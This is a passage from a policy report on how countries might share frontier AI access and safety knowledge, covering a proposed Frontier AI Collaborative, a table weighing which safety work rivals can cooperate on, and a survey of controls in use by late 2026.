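Control by a broad coalition would be more dangerous. A system good enough to protect the world from other AI would probably be built from a highly capable general model, so it would itself be an especially attractive target for misuse. The Collaborative would need to restrict the movement of model weights, and might have to exclude states likely to use AI for non-peaceful purposes. Ho and colleagues leave open whether the Collaborative could be powerful enough to improve international stability without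 spreading dangerous systems.

The two aims also call for different institutions. A health ministry can meet most of its needs without the newest model, so an organisation modelled on Gavi could start with hosted services, narrow tools and training, and would not need to hold frontier weights. A coalition that controlled frontier AI would need a few very secure sites and strict rules for members. If one institution did both jobs, the people securing the frontier models would face pressure to share more, and a vaccine programme's computer contract could become a matter of national security.

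### Which safety knowledge countries can share

Suppliers can share knowledge about safety even when they won't share models. In the early 1960s, for example, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for Permissive Action Links, locks that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. The designs were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets, and both countries gained if neither launched a weapon by accident.

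Many AI techniques can improve both safety and capability. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model on people's judgments of its answers. This training can make a model both better behaved and more useful.

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* assesses whether cooperation in an area would advance AI everywhere, help a rival catch up, expose secrets or give a partner a chance to do harm. It concludes that cooperation is easier on verification methods and shared protocols than on infrastructure and evaluations.

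| Area | What countries might share | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Ways to check a claim, such as how much computing a training run used | Inspectors could learn about a site's security, or a partner could hide a flaw that lets it cheat |
| Protocols | Definitions of an incident, reporting forms, standards for protecting weights | States could push standards that favour their own companies |
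| Infrastructure | Testing software or a shared research cluster | Members could use the same machines to build stronger models |
| Evaluations | Tests of a model's abilities and safety | Tests could reveal secrets, or show how to get better performance from a dangerous model |

The risk of sharing AI testing methods depends on the specific method. A test for false or biased medical answers is fairly safe to share, but a test of whether a model can attack a power grid may reveal how the grid works. Methods for drawing out a model's best performance are especially sensitive, because a technique that helps a tester measure a dangerous ability can also help an attacker use it. For example, simply telling language models to "think step by step" greatly improved their results on many tasks.

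Partners can reduce some of the danger by developing verification tools in public and paying people to find flaws, which makes hidden weaknesses more likely to be found. Outside researchers also don't always need a model's weights. They can develop safety tests through hosted access, as Ho and colleagues note. Studying a model's internal workings does require the weights, but an older and less sensitive model may be enough.

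These rankings are expert judgments about cooperation between rivals such as the United States and China. A country without a frontier developer is much less likely to gain a strategic advantage from a shared test. Our health ministry could give its neighbours a list of questions the model answered wrongly in their common language and a form for reporting harm to patients, neither of which would help anyone train a more powerful model.

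### What was in use by late 2026

By late 2026, companies were already using the controls they could adopt on their own, but those that would require a supplier to share control or promise continued access were mostly still proposals.

| Method | In use | Still a proposal or under research |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted access | Account monitoring and bans | Access guaranteed by treaty, hosting by several states |
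| Staged release | Project Glasswing and its successor | Common rules for choosing who gets early access |
| Narrow tools | Applications in health and agriculture | A large international fund to develop them |
| Shared computing | Public research computers, mostly in rich countries | Regional pools of chips, routine checks for high-risk training |
| Controls on chips | Export restrictions | Flexible limits built into the chips, which GovAI said in early 2025 needed more research |
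| Cash | Ordinary foreign aid | Large-scale sharing of AI profits |
| Money for testing | Some national institutes | A dedicated share of the proposed $3 billion fund |
| International provider | None on the scale of the Frontier AI Collaborative | The Collaborative itself |

Money is a problem even for the simpler proposals. The Bridgetown declaration named no donors for the $3 billion fund, Berliner Zeitung reports.

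A treaty that guarantees access appears no closer, and Iran was still asking for non-discriminatory access at WAICO's first meeting. Until then, a ministry can ask for some of the same protection in its contract with a provider, including several months' notice before the provider retires a model, a copy of the ministry's records in a format another system can read, and the right to switch the service off.
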